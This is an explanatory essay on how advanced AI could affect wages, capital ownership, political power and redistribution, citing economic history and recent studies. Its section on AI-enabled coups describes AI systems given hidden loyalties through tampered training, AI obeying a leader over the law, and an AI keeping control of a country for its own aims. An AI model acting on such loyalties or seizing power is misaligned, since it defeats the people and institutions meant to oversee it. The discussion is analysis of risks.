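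The disagreement is about whether customers will treat the machine version as a near substitute. Trammell and Patel think "full automation" in the economic sense requires only that. Some people may go on hiring human musicians, but if most switch to machines as machine music becomes plentiful, human musicians will not share in the growth. In the invented economy with an output of 300, pay would stay at 60 only if customers spent 20 per cent of all income on human work, which seems possible. Pay would keep up with output only if they spent 60 per cent, which seems hard to believe.

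The jobs that survive may also go to few people. In a version of Korinek and Suh's model where workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of superstars can earn rising wages while most people's labour loses its value. Trammell and Ho (2026) point out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that inequality could rise greatly even if many well-paid jobs remain, because capital owners' share of income might still go up.

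If AI makes goods cheap enough, workers could buy more even with lower dollar wages, but Korinek and Suh measure wages in output, meaning goods and services. When pay falls from 60 to 30 in the invented example, workers can buy half as much, even after accounting for lower prices. Poorer people would lose less than this if the things they need fell in price faster than average. For example, a free AI doctor would matter more to someone who cannot afford a human one than to a millionaire. But rents could rise if machines and people competed for land.

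### Who owns the machines

Many people who live on wages also own capital, often through a pension, so they would receive some of the owners' gains. How much they receive depends on how widely ownership is spread. Trammell and Patel report that in 2023 the wealthiest 1 per cent of American households owned 54 per cent of the public stock held by households, and the next 9 per cent owned 39 per cent. The next 40 per cent owned 6 per cent, and the bottom half owned 1 per cent. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans had no stock.

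We can apply these proportions to the economy whose output triples by assuming that all capital is as unequally owned as stock and guessing that the bottom half earns roughly 20 per cent of all pay, the middle group 45 per cent and the wealthiest tenth 35 per cent. The bottom half's income then falls from 12.4 to 8.7, a loss of 30 per cent. The income of the middle group, which is 40 per cent of the population, barely changes, from 29.4 to 29.7, because the extra income from its small holdings roughly offsets its lost pay. The wealthiest tenth's income rises from 58 to 262.

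Pension rights that the stock figures leave out would make this result less severe. Homes make up about half of the poorer half's wealth, but they would help less than that suggests, because an ordinary house does nothing to produce AI, robots or energy. Private companies would make the result worse, because ordinary investors have little access to them. Their share of American corporate capital rose from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent, and several leading AI companies grew up as private companies. When Trammell and Patel wrote, the sultan of Oman could invest directly in Elon Musk's company xAI, but an American worker's 401(k) retirement account could not. Ordinary investors could get a small indirect stake in some AI companies, for example through Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI. Pension savers can invest in a private company if it later sells shares to the public, but by then the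 price reflects its early growth.

Trammell and Patel expect much more inequality than in the invented example. They measure it with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. The coefficient is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, and the highest on record for any country is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014. Trammell and Patel think it could reach about 0.95 if nearly all income came from capital. It might then keep rising, because the rich save more and get better returns, and a family that lost its capital could not earn it back by working. They conclude that only a global, progressive tax on capital could prevent this.

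Albrecht accepts that AI may raise the owners' share but doubts that it will approach 100 per cent. He argues that this would require either machines that replace people perfectly in everything or capital that grows faster than labour income forever. In the second case, each additional machine must earn enough to cover its loss of value and give savers the return they want. Rapid progress makes this harder because existing equipment loses value faster. If AI hardware loses 30 per cent of its value a year and savers want 3 per cent, machines must return 33 per cent a year however many there are. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with the owners' share at 70 or 80 per cent.

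This is a good objection to the claim that the heirs of today's rich would own everything, but it does less to reassure wage earners. If the labour share fell from 60 to 30 per cent and stayed there, output would have to double just to keep their pay where it was. Korinek and Suh assume machines that return 50 per cent a year without limit, which meets even Albrecht's condition, but nobody yet knows whether real machines could do that. Albrecht is also too gloomy about the first case when he writes that perfect substitution would make labour worthless. Restrepo shows that a person who can do a machine's work is worth what the machine costs.

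Trammell and Patel say in a note they added later that absolute wages "may even be very high" after full automation. Their argument is about inequality, so most people could be much richer than today and still own almost nothing. Whether that would be a dystopia depends less on what people could buy than on whether the owners' wealth gave them lasting power over everyone else.

The danger of actual poverty is greater between countries than within them. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported equipment and know-how make their underused workers more productive. If machines replace workers, that advantage disappears, and a country's relative income will depend mainly on how much capital it started with. Few countries could rely on natural resources instead, since these earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income and foreigners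 own many of them. Amodei hopes that AI could make poor countries grow by 20 per cent a year, but that growth would then depend on money from abroad, and foreign investors would keep the returns on whatever they owned.

### The figures up to late 2026

The American labour share fell from 53.7 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to 52.9 per cent in the second, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures reported in Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026). UA.News's *Labor's share of US economic output falls to record 52.8%* (2026) gives almost the same figure and an average of about 55.6 per cent for the current decade. A separate Commerce Department series, which compares wages and benefits with gross domestic income, stood at 49.6 per cent in the third quarter, according to *Combined Income of All US Workers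 Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) from Common Dreams, a progressive news site. That would make 2026 the first year since 1929 in which workers got less than half. The two series measure different things, so the gap between them does not mean that the share fell by three points in a quarter.

AI cannot explain most of this decline. Common Dreams dates the peak to about 1970, when labour's share of national income was roughly 58 per cent, and says the fall sped up in the 2000s, long before chatbots. The usual explanations are weaker unions and the movement of factory jobs overseas. Workers were missing out on growth but were not, on average, getting poorer. Real weekly earnings were about the same at the end of June 2026 as at the start of the year, while productivity rose.

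The clearest sign of AI in the job market is among young people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. But the title of their update begins "No Widespread Displacement", and in September Wu found no spike in graduate unemployment.

These findings are compatible. If a fifth of young workers (an invented figure) would normally hold jobs exposed to AI, a 19 per cent shortfall in those jobs would affect about 4 per cent of all young workers, most of whom might find other work. The unemployment rate would then hardly change, even if their new jobs were worse. A gap between two groups also cannot measure AI's effect on the whole economy, because it widens whether one group does better or the other does worse.

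Weak hiring in general is also little evidence of AI's effects. American employers added 584,000 jobs in 2025, down from 2 million in 2024. Raymond Robertson, an economist quoted by UA.News, thinks automation is displacing some workers. But Mark Regets of the National Foundation for American Policy links slower labour force growth to stricter immigration policy, and his organisation counts 1.1 to 1.4 million fewer foreign-born workers since January 2025. Unemployment was 4.2 per cent in September 2026.

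Such data can refute the claim that AI has already put most people out of work, but they can neither confirm nor refute Korinek and Suh's forecast, in which wages behave normally until machines can do most tasks. It would be more telling if real wages fell across many occupations while output and the return on capital both rose. A recession can also reduce wages, but it normally reduces output and profits too.

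## Would those in power share the gains?

A collapse in wages need not make most people poor if the owners of AI give up a modest part of their gains. Whether they would do so depends on who has power over whom. Economists studying this question usually start with Britain in the late 18th and 19th centuries, where machines first made a whole country richer.

### Engels' pause

In 1845 the socialist writer Friedrich Engels described English industrialists growing rich while their workers stayed poor. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) argues that his account was largely accurate for the period he saw. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 per cent, but the average real wage (pay after allowing for prices) rose by only 12 per cent, with no growth at all from 1800 to 1830. Labour's share of national income fell from about 60 per cent in the late 18th century to about half by the middle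 of the 19th, while capital owners' share and rate of profit both roughly doubled. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 per cent and the real wage by 123 per cent.

In Allen's account, the owners ended the pause without meaning to. The new technology needed a lot of capital, so profits rose. The owners saved and invested part of those profits, and after about 1850 there was enough capital for the technology. From then on, wages rose along with productivity. Allen's model reproduces both phases without any change in workers' political power. But wages rise in the model because more capital makes workers more valuable, which might not happen if the capital could do the workers' jobs.

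Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, doubts that the owners gained at the workers' expense. He corrects the 46 per cent to 39 and points out that the prices of what workers made and what they bought moved differently. Cotton cloth, much of it exported, became far cheaper, but the cost of living did not fall as much. Pay therefore kept up with the value of what workers produced, even though it bought them little more. On his figures, labour's share rose from 55.8 per cent in 1800 to 60.2 per cent in 1860, and profits grew at the expense of landlords' rents.

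He also stresses that there was little to share. By 1820, after fifty years of famous inventions, output per worker had risen by 16 per cent and real earnings by 12 per cent. The population was growing so fast that in earlier times wages would have fallen by about a quarter. Two other series, by Gregory Clark and by Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf, show earnings rising by 46.5 and 35 per cent between 1780 and 1840, which would almost erase the pause, though Crafts sees no good reason to prefer them. If he is right, the industrial revolution shows that workers may wait half a century for a decent rise, but growth was too slow to reveal what owners do with the proceeds of rapid growth.

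### The handloom weavers

That dispute is about averages. Historians agree that the handloom weavers, who wove cotton at home, suffered terribly.

Spinning machines at first made weavers better off. Spinning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn took more than 50,000 hours of labour in the early 1700s and 300 by about 1795. Many people who had spun at home lost that work, but the cheap yarn increased demand for weavers, and former spinners could earn good money at a loom. Then factories adopted the power loom, and a handloom weaver's weekly pay fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820. A week's income bought 100 pounds of flour or 55 pounds of meat around 1800, but only about a third as much food some twenty years later. About 240,000 people were still handloom weavers in 1820, because factories employed only some 11,000 people in weaving and no other industry was growing fast enough to take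 the rest.

The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main book saying he had changed his mind, and he wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work that labour does, there would be no demand for labour.

Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, think the weavers' misery probably changed Ricardo's mind. They use the case to restate the argument of their book *Power and Progress* that workers share in the gains from technology only if it creates demand for labour and they have enough power to claim part of the proceeds. The demand can come from new tasks or from growth in related work, as when mechanised spinning increased demand for weavers. Workers in early industrial Britain had little power. Fewer than 10 per cent of men could vote before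 1832, and the law forbade workers to bargain collectively. When perhaps 60,000 people gathered in Manchester in 1819 to demand political reform, the authorities broke up the meeting by force, in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

Allen attributes the end of the pause to investment, while Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on new tasks and politics. For the first rise in pay, Allen's explanation fits the dates better. Real wages grew by 0.86 per cent a year from 1830 to 1860, but Parliament gave large numbers of working men the vote only in 1867 and 1884. Politics explains more of what followed. Taxes rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927, although by then Britain was also paying for the First World War. Riso (2026), in *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed*, credits labour laws, public education and social insurance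 with spreading the gains of industrialisation. These institutions did spread the gains, but wages had been rising for decades before most of them existed.

British workers became valuable to employers before they gained political power. Advanced AI might take away workers' value to employers but leave them their political power, at least for a time.

### Why rulers give anything away

Elites in the 19th-century West gave poor people the vote even though they could expect those voters to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that they did so because they feared revolution and could not prevent it with money alone.

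The threat of revolution comes and goes. In the model, the poor are a majority, and in some years they can overthrow the government and seize the country's capital, though this destroys part of it. The rich can offer them money in those years, but the poor know that the payments will stop once the danger has passed.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the rich pay the poor 10 in any year when revolution is possible, and that a successful revolution would be worth 5 a year to the poor for ever. If revolution is possible in eight years out of ten, the poor can expect about 8 a year and will accept the money. If it is possible in only one year out of ten, they can expect about 1 a year after this year's payment. They would then do better to revolt while they can, unless the rich offer something lasting, such as the vote, which would let a poor majority set taxes every year.

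A well-organised working class may therefore be less likely to win the vote, since rulers who face a constant threat of revolt can credibly promise to keep paying workers. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this is why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party of the time, got a welfare state instead.

The timing of reforms gives this theory some support. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* notes that after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany, democratic reforms followed in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. Fear among the elite could explain this, but so could a change in ideas that the elite shared with everyone else. Acemoglu and Robinson concede that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class all played a part, especially in giving women the vote. This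 matters for AI because an elite that shares out of conviction might keep sharing once it has nothing to fear.

A simple rule combines the fear of revolt with workers' ability to withhold their labour. Rulers share if

T < W + qR,

where T is what sharing costs them, W is the output they lose when people refuse to work, q is the chance that refusing to share costs them their position, and R is what they would then lose. All the numbers in the table are invented, and T is always 10.

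| | W | q | R | W + qR | Do rulers share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before advanced AI | 40 | 0.2 | 100 | 60 | Yes |
| AI does the work and protects the rulers | 0 | 0.02 | 100 | 2 | No |
| The same, after growth has tripled R | 0 | 0.02 | 300 | 6 | No |
| AI does the work, but people can still remove their rulers | 0 | 0.2 | 100 | 20 | Yes |

The last row shows that people can lose all their economic leverage and still get a share if they keep their political leverage. The rule ignores goodwill and treats presidents, generals and shareholders as one group with one interest, but it does separate two effects that AI might have. Replacing workers reduces W, while replacing soldiers, police and officials reduces q, because they are the people whose refusal usually brings a government down.

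### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes and profits, and because people can threaten their hold on power. For example, a government builds schools because educated workers pay more tax, and a software company does its engineers' laundry because they might otherwise leave. Drago and Laine predict that AI will weaken both reasons. Once AI supplies the revenue, states and companies will have no reason to keep investing in people.

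Drago and Laine's model is the rentier state, a country funded mainly by a resource such as oil instead of by taxes on its citizens. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has untapped minerals worth more than $24 trillion, yet an estimated 73.5 per cent of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil because oil runs out, which gives governments a reason to develop other industries. Oil states also need people to run the wells, the ministries and the army, and AI might eventually do all of that work.

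Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Oil provides about 30 per cent of government revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun if AI companies came to supply a share similar to oil's in other countries.

They also respond to the claim that people will always want human teachers. Parents may well want them, but parents without wages could not pay them, and a state that gained nothing from educated workers would have no financial reason to pay them either.

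The argument is strong for companies, which seldom pay people they do not need. It is weaker for governments, because democracies do not support only those who bring in revenue. They spend heavily on pensions because retired people vote. Drago and Laine include votes among the reasons the powerful care about people, so the answer for governments depends on whether votes would still influence them once the voters produced nothing.

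There may also be ways to keep W above zero for longer. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025), in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, point out that AI companies need new information from journalists, researchers and artists. One journalist who withholds an article loses a little income and changes nothing. A body that represented thousands of them could demand payment or set conditions on use, as a trade union does, although it might need exemptions from competition law. Such bargaining would work only while AI companies depended on people for this information, and they would depend on them much less if AI could do its own research and reporting.

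A commenter on the forum LessWrong objects to *The Intelligence Curse* that AI able to run an entire economy would already be dangerous, and expects people to lose control of it before anyone has to worry about jobs. This is a good objection to treating the curse as the only danger, but it doesn't affect the claim that the curse would follow if the AI stayed obedient.

### What oil does to democracy

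Norway is the obvious counterexample. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and Norwegians are among the richest people in the world. Drago and Laine accept this, and explain that Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials and a free press when it found oil. They cite a study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic did not.

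This is encouraging for the United States and other democracies that might grow rich from AI, but Norway's case is only partly comparable. About 70 per cent of its government's revenue still comes from sources other than oil, and most Norwegian adults have jobs that somebody needs them to do. In terms of the rule, Norway kept a high q and a high W. There is no example of a democracy whose citizens had almost no economic value, so nobody knows how long such a democracy would last.

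Scholars also dispute how much harm oil does. The economist Paul Krugman calls the resource curse a familiar but controversial proposition. The term covers two claims. One is that resource exports crowd out other industries. Frankel (2026), in *Is the US Falling Victim to the Resource Curse?*, says experience in Norway, Australia, Chile and the United States does not support this. The other is that resource income weakens governments' need to answer to their people, and the intelligence curse relies on this second claim.

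The political scientist Michael Ross made the best-known case for that second claim in 2001. He compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested that oil money lets rulers keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in 2011 that such comparisons may get the cause wrong. A badly governed country with a weak economy will depend heavily on oil because it produces little else, so dependence and dictatorship can go together even if oil does no political harm. They followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from the 19th century, and compared each country with its own past. Countries did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on resources, and some results suggested they became more democratic.

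Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, raise the possibility that both sides are partly right because the political curse exists only at certain times or in certain places. The United States and Canada industrialised with the help of resource income and stayed democratic. Oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela, but that democracy later decayed while the oil was still flowing. The curse may have begun only with the sharp rise in oil prices in the 1970s.

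Ross and Jørgen Andersen suggest that the date reflects a change in who received the oil money. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poor countries, and afterwards governments nationalised the industry and took the money themselves. If they are right, a ruler's direct control of the income endangers democracy more than the resource itself does. AI companies in the United States belong to private shareholders, so the American government would have to tax them, and it would still need laws, courts and elected legislators to do so. The danger would grow if a government took over the leading AI company, or if the company's owners gained control of the state.

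Oil states also differ widely. Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two autocracies with similar resource income per head, slightly above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014. Oman's rulers expanded public services, and deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, a small circle around the president kept the money, most people stayed extremely poor, and infant deaths were still 109 per thousand in 2010. Eibl and Hertog attribute the generosity of Oman and most other Gulf monarchies to credible threats of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones.

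### Taking power with obedient AI

The intelligence curse works through incentives and could take decades. A coup could reach the same result in days.

Seizing a country has always required the help of many people. In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev, and they failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that a handful of people could seize power without such help if advanced AI did the work of soldiers, analysts and administrators.

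They describe three ways this might become possible. A head of state or a company's chief executive might command AI systems that obey only that person and ignore the law. Someone with access to the training process might give systems a hidden loyalty that would remain after the army or the civil service began using them. Or a small group might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks. These routes can overlap, since people with sole access to the best systems are also well placed to tamper with them.

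All three need AI that does what the people who control it want, so better technical control does not prevent them and may even help bring them about. Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which elites share power because they fear revolution, also has a gap, because it assumes that nobody can take the vote back. They acknowledge that coups happen, but reason that it is hard to exclude people from politics once they have parties and voting rights. Much of that difficulty is that the people needed to exclude them might refuse. If AI did it instead, the vote would be a much less reliable promise that elites will keep sharing power.

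A coup of this kind would still be risky for those who attempted it. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* argues that the plotters would have to trust their AI with real power just when letting other people supervise it would be most dangerous for them. If the system had aims of its own, it could then keep control of the country. That risk might deter a cautious plotter, but many plotters in history have been reckless.

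AI systems could also refuse to take part, as the Soviet troops did. Boaz Barak thinks relying on this is "doomed to fail". In his July 2026 Windows on Theory essay, he argues that a system on a classified network has too little information to tell whether an order is part of a plot, and that armed forces will insist on systems that follow clear and predictable rules. He also does not want companies to build AI that decides for itself when to leak secrets or defy an elected government. He would rather give strong AI to legislators, courts, journalists and citizens so that they can watch the people in charge. An AI monitor could read far more documents than a human inspector, and its operators could erase its memory afterwards, which makes it safer to show it secrets. This is more democratic than trusting the AI's own judgment, but a monitor can only report a coup, so someone else would still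 have to stop it.

### If people keep the vote

Barak is much less worried about a permanent underclass than about the end of democracy. He thinks such an underclass is "not tenable" as long as the United States remains democratic. Neither main party has many principled believers in completely free markets, and fear or dislike of AI is one of the few things that unite their voters. If AI hurt most voters, he says, the government would have to respond, though a planned response would be better than a panicked one.

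This is a strong argument, and the last row of the table shows why. Voters can remove a government even if they are not useful to anyone. The British weavers had no market for their work and no vote, but an American who lost a job to AI in 2030 would still have a vote.

However, the argument applies to a majority of voters, and a majority may not lose their income at once. If AI replaced translators one year and accountants the next, each group would be a minority when it needed help, and people who still had jobs might resent paying for it. By the time a majority had lost their income, the owners of AI would have had years to acquire influence. The argument also doesn't apply to foreigners. American voters could make American companies support American citizens, but people in Kenya or Bangladesh can't vote in the United States, where the companies pay tax.

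Barak himself says that democracy may not survive. Existing laws against abuses of power were not designed for what AI makes possible, such as identifying anonymous people or watching an entire population. Legislatures and courts have been slower than presidents and ministries to adopt AI, so they may be unable to keep up with the officials they are meant to restrain. A few people with exclusive use of the best models could also gain a lasting political advantage. His argument is therefore a reason to put defending elections ahead of any particular scheme for sharing income.

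### If sharing costs almost nothing

Scott Alexander and others argue that growth will solve much of the problem, because a very rich society can support everyone without the rich noticing. Barak similarly says that any massive economic effect of AI would come with massive growth, which could both pay for a larger safety net and reduce the government's deficit.

If AI raised output in the invented economy described earlier from 100 to 10,000 while workers' pay fell from 60 to nothing, restoring their old income would cost 0.6 per cent of the new output. This makes agreement much easier to reach in a democracy, because politicians can compensate the losers without lowering the winners' standard of living.

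The low cost of sharing is a weaker reason to share for rulers whom nobody can remove. In the table, tripling R raised the right side of the rule from 2 to 6, still less than the 10 that sharing cost. Larger growth would change the result, since with q at 0.02 rulers will pay 10 to protect anything worth more than 500. But if better surveillance cut q to 0.002, that threshold would rise to 5,000, and if q were zero, no fortune would be large enough. Growth also makes no difference if people want a constant share of output, because T then rises as fast as R.

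Those in power might still share out of goodwill, which the rule leaves out. Foreign aid is a rough guide to how much rich people give to those who have almost no power over them. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of their national income, but most have never done so. In recent years they have given around 0.3 per cent. In the invented economy, 0.3 per cent of output would be 30, or half of what the workers used to earn. People are usually more generous to fellow citizens than to foreigners, so the true figure might be higher. But Equatorial Guinea's rulers could easily have afforded to save thousands of children's lives and did not.

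A government that believed it was in a race might share even less. Drago and Laine suggest that a country which taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind rivals that let their companies reinvest the money. Growth would not weaken this motive, because the government would still care about its position relative to other countries.

Even generous rulers would leave people dependent on their generosity. Barak writes that he would not want to live under the control of a small unelected group even if everyone were well off. Acemoglu and Robinson's model gives a practical reason to agree with him, because rulers who share the gains by choice can stop whenever they like, and people without work or votes could do nothing about it. People would have a much better chance of securing a lasting claim to the gains, through the tax system or ownership, while employers and governments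 still needed their work and votes.

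## What would sharing the gains take?

To give people a lasting claim on AI's gains, a government could give them income or ownership of the capital that produces it. Trammell and Ho rank the main proposals by how much control over that capital ordinary people would get. Philanthropy gives them none. A universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone, leaves them only the control they have as voters. Under a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns shares on the public's behalf, so it can vote as a shareholder and still collect dividends if a company moves abroad. Universal basic capital goes further and gives each citizen their own shares. At the far end of the scale, citizens would also hold switches that could shut down particular machines, so they could withhold capital much as strikers withhold labour. Trammell and Ho offer the switches only as an illustration and acknowledge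 the immense risks of fitting them to critical infrastructure.

### Cash, services and shares

Taxpayers fund a universal basic income, and the legislature sets its size. People can spend the money on whatever they need most, but a later legislature can cut the payments. The Chinese think-tank Pangoal, writing in Yicai (2026), warns that governments mostly expand welfare in good times and that they cut the benefits with the widest coverage first when money runs short.

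Cash also doesn't help people who need a hospital bed if there aren't enough beds. Supporters of universal basic services therefore want the government to provide free health care, education and perhaps housing and transport. Providing these services in bulk lowers the cost per person, but people have to take what officials provide, and large public systems can become rigid.

A capital stake is harder to cut, because the government would have to take back property that people already own. Its weakness is that people can sell it. Someone who sold their shares to pay off a debt would lose the dividends for good, and the buyer would probably be richer than the seller. A government could restrict sales, but then why not hand out cash and let people buy shares if they want them? Trammell and Ho give three possible reasons to prefer shares. People used to living on wages may save too little. Concentrated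 ownership can harm everyone else if the owners turn their wealth into political power. And small savers cannot buy into many private companies, while a large investor can.

The last of these is an argument for a public fund. But whoever runs a fund controls the votes attached to its shares, and a government that owns companies also buys from them and regulates them. In the Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill*, the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin asks who would get a military contract if the Pentagon owned shares in one supplier and a competitor offered a better price. A government that relied on an AI company's dividends might likewise hesitate to order a dangerous but profitable model off the market.

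A windfall clause, in which an AI company promises in advance to give away a large part of any extreme profits, needs no legislation. Suppose a company thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of making $1 trillion and promises to give away half. The promise costs it $5 billion on average, which it might accept for the sake of its reputation. But if the trillion did arrive, its shareholders would have a $500 billion incentive to look for a way out, and the courts would have to enforce the promise against one of the most powerful organisations in the world.

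### Taxing an economy without wages

Most of these schemes need tax revenue, and governments now get much of theirs from wages. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, work out which taxes would still raise money as AI replaced labour. (Anton Korinek has an unpaid seat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, as the Brookings Institution discloses.) In their model, the most that a wage tax can raise, as a share of output, is

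s / (1 + εs),

where s is the labour share and ε measures how much less people work when they keep less of their pay. If ε is 0.5, a figure chosen for illustration, the maximum is 46 per cent of output when the labour share is 60 per cent, but only 9.5 per cent when the labour share is 10 per cent. American taxes of all kinds now raise about 25 per cent of output. Even the most lucrative wage tax would then raise less than half of that, although output itself would probably be much larger.

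Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax what people spend. A consumption tax of 25 per cent works like a 20 per cent tax on both wages and existing wealth, because $100 from either source buys only $80 worth of goods. It reaches people who live off capital without discouraging them from saving, since they pay the same rate whenever they spend. A tax on the ordinary return to capital makes saving less rewarding, so investors build fewer machines and there is less to share.

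A government can heavily tax rents, meaning returns above what it takes to attract the investment, without deterring useful activity. Land values and monopoly profits are examples. But it is hard to tell a monopoly profit from the reward for a risky bet that succeeded, and many AI investments are risky bets.

A tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that language models produce, is sensible when a household pays it on a chatbot subscription but wasteful when a drug company pays it on research, because it makes new drugs more expensive to find. Taxes on robots or computing hardware fall on investment, so Korinek and Lockwood would mostly delay them. A separate argument for taxing robots early is that it would encourage companies to develop technology that helps workers instead of replacing them, but the tax stops having this effect once labour has lost most of its value.

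Consumption taxes have limits too. If the rate is very high, people evade the tax or do more for themselves at home. Korinek and Lockwood accept a tax on capital income as the second-best choice when a government cannot raise the consumption tax any further.

They also consider a more distant economy in which AI systems reinvest most of what they produce and people consume little of it. A consumption tax would then miss most of the output. The government would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly, and a higher tax today would leave less capital to tax later, just as a larger catch today leaves fewer fish for tomorrow. In their simple model, the best annual tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at around 4 per cent. Such a tax would work only if the AI systems, or whoever ran them, obeyed the tax authorities.

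### What $1,000 a month would cost

The United States has roughly 270 million adults and an annual output of about $31 trillion, according to rounded official figures for 2025. Paying each adult $12,000 a year would cost $3.24 trillion. The money could come from a consumption tax or from a public fund that pays out 5 per cent of its value each year. Korinek and Lockwood put consumption at about two-thirds of income, so the tax would have a base of about $20.7 trillion.

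| | Output today | Output doubles, people consume two-thirds of it | Output doubles, people consume one-third of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost as a share of output | 10.5% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Extra consumption tax needed | 15.7% | 7.8% | 15.7% |
| Fund needed at a 5% payout | $65 trillion | $65 trillion | $65 trillion |
| Fund as a multiple of annual output | 2.1 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

Doubling output halves the tax rate needed to fund a fixed payment, but only if consumption grows with output. In the last column, the owners of AI reinvest the extra output, so the tax base and the tax rate stay the same. If the payment rose with output to $24,000, the rate would return to 15.7 per cent even in the middle column.

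The tax would come on top of existing ones. Korinek and Lockwood estimate that replacing all present American taxes with a consumption tax would take a rate of about 37.5 per cent, so a government that could tax only consumption would need a total rate of about 53 per cent. People would also pay the tax when they spent the $12,000, so it would buy about $10,400 worth of goods at today's prices. Anyone who spent less than the average would still gain, because everyone would get the same payment but pay tax in proportion to their spending.

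A fund of $65 trillion is far larger than any current proposal. Senator Bernie Sanders estimates that his proposed AI fund would hold nearly $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). If only adults received the money, they would get about $1,300 each, a ninth of the $12,000 the costing requires. AI companies would have to become about nine times as valuable for the fund to pay the full amount. That is conceivable if AI does most of the world's work, and the public's income would then grow without a new law, which is an advantage of ownership over a fixed tax. Until then, a fund could supplement wages but not replace them.

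### Alaska, Norway and a cash trial

Alaska set up its Permanent Fund 50 years ago with oil revenue and has paid residents a yearly dividend for decades. The payment was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, according to the findings in Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. It fell by 70 per cent in three years. The fall reflects political decisions as well as oil and stock prices, because since 2016 Alaska's politicians have ignored the old formula and set the dividend in the annual budget, where even a popular payment has to compete with schools and roads for money.

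Norway's fund has grown to about $2.3 trillion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders pushes for 50% public ownership of American AI companies*. Norway spends the money on public services instead of sending people cheques, and its budget rule limits withdrawals to about 3 per cent of the fund a year over time. That allows about $12,000 of spending per person, close to the sum in the costing. At this more cautious rate, an American fund would need to hold $108 trillion, not $65 trillion, to pay every adult the same amount. Fortune (2026) reports that Texas and New Mexico have also used their funds mainly for services, in their case education.

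OpenResearch, a research organisation that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, helped to fund, ran the largest recent American test of cash payments. From 2020 it gave 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 others $50 a month for comparison. It reported in 2024 that those who got the larger sum worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the others and spent more on basic needs such as food and rent.

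Across a whole country today, the fall in work would reduce output and the tax revenue needed to pay for the scheme. These losses would shrink towards zero if machines could do the work equally well, so the trial probably overstates this drawback of a UBI after advanced AI. It shows much less about whether $12,000 would be enough, because most recipients also had wages. It also cannot show what would happen if everyone in a city got the money and landlords could raise rents.

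### What governments had done by December 2026

By December 2026, neither the US government nor California, where many leading AI companies are based, had enacted a regular payment to citizens from AI profits. But the federal government had started to buy shares in companies. The Cato Institute counted 41 companies in which the government had acquired or sought a stake, with 15 deals closed and four partly closed. The best known is a 10 per cent stake in the chipmaker Intel, which cost $8.9 billion.

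These purchases could start a wealth fund, but the government does not have to pass the returns on to the public. The Intel stake is also small, at about $33 per American adult. In late November President Trump said he had thought about taking a stake in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026) reports that he had not yet raised the idea with the company and that his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, objected because Nvidia does not need government aid.

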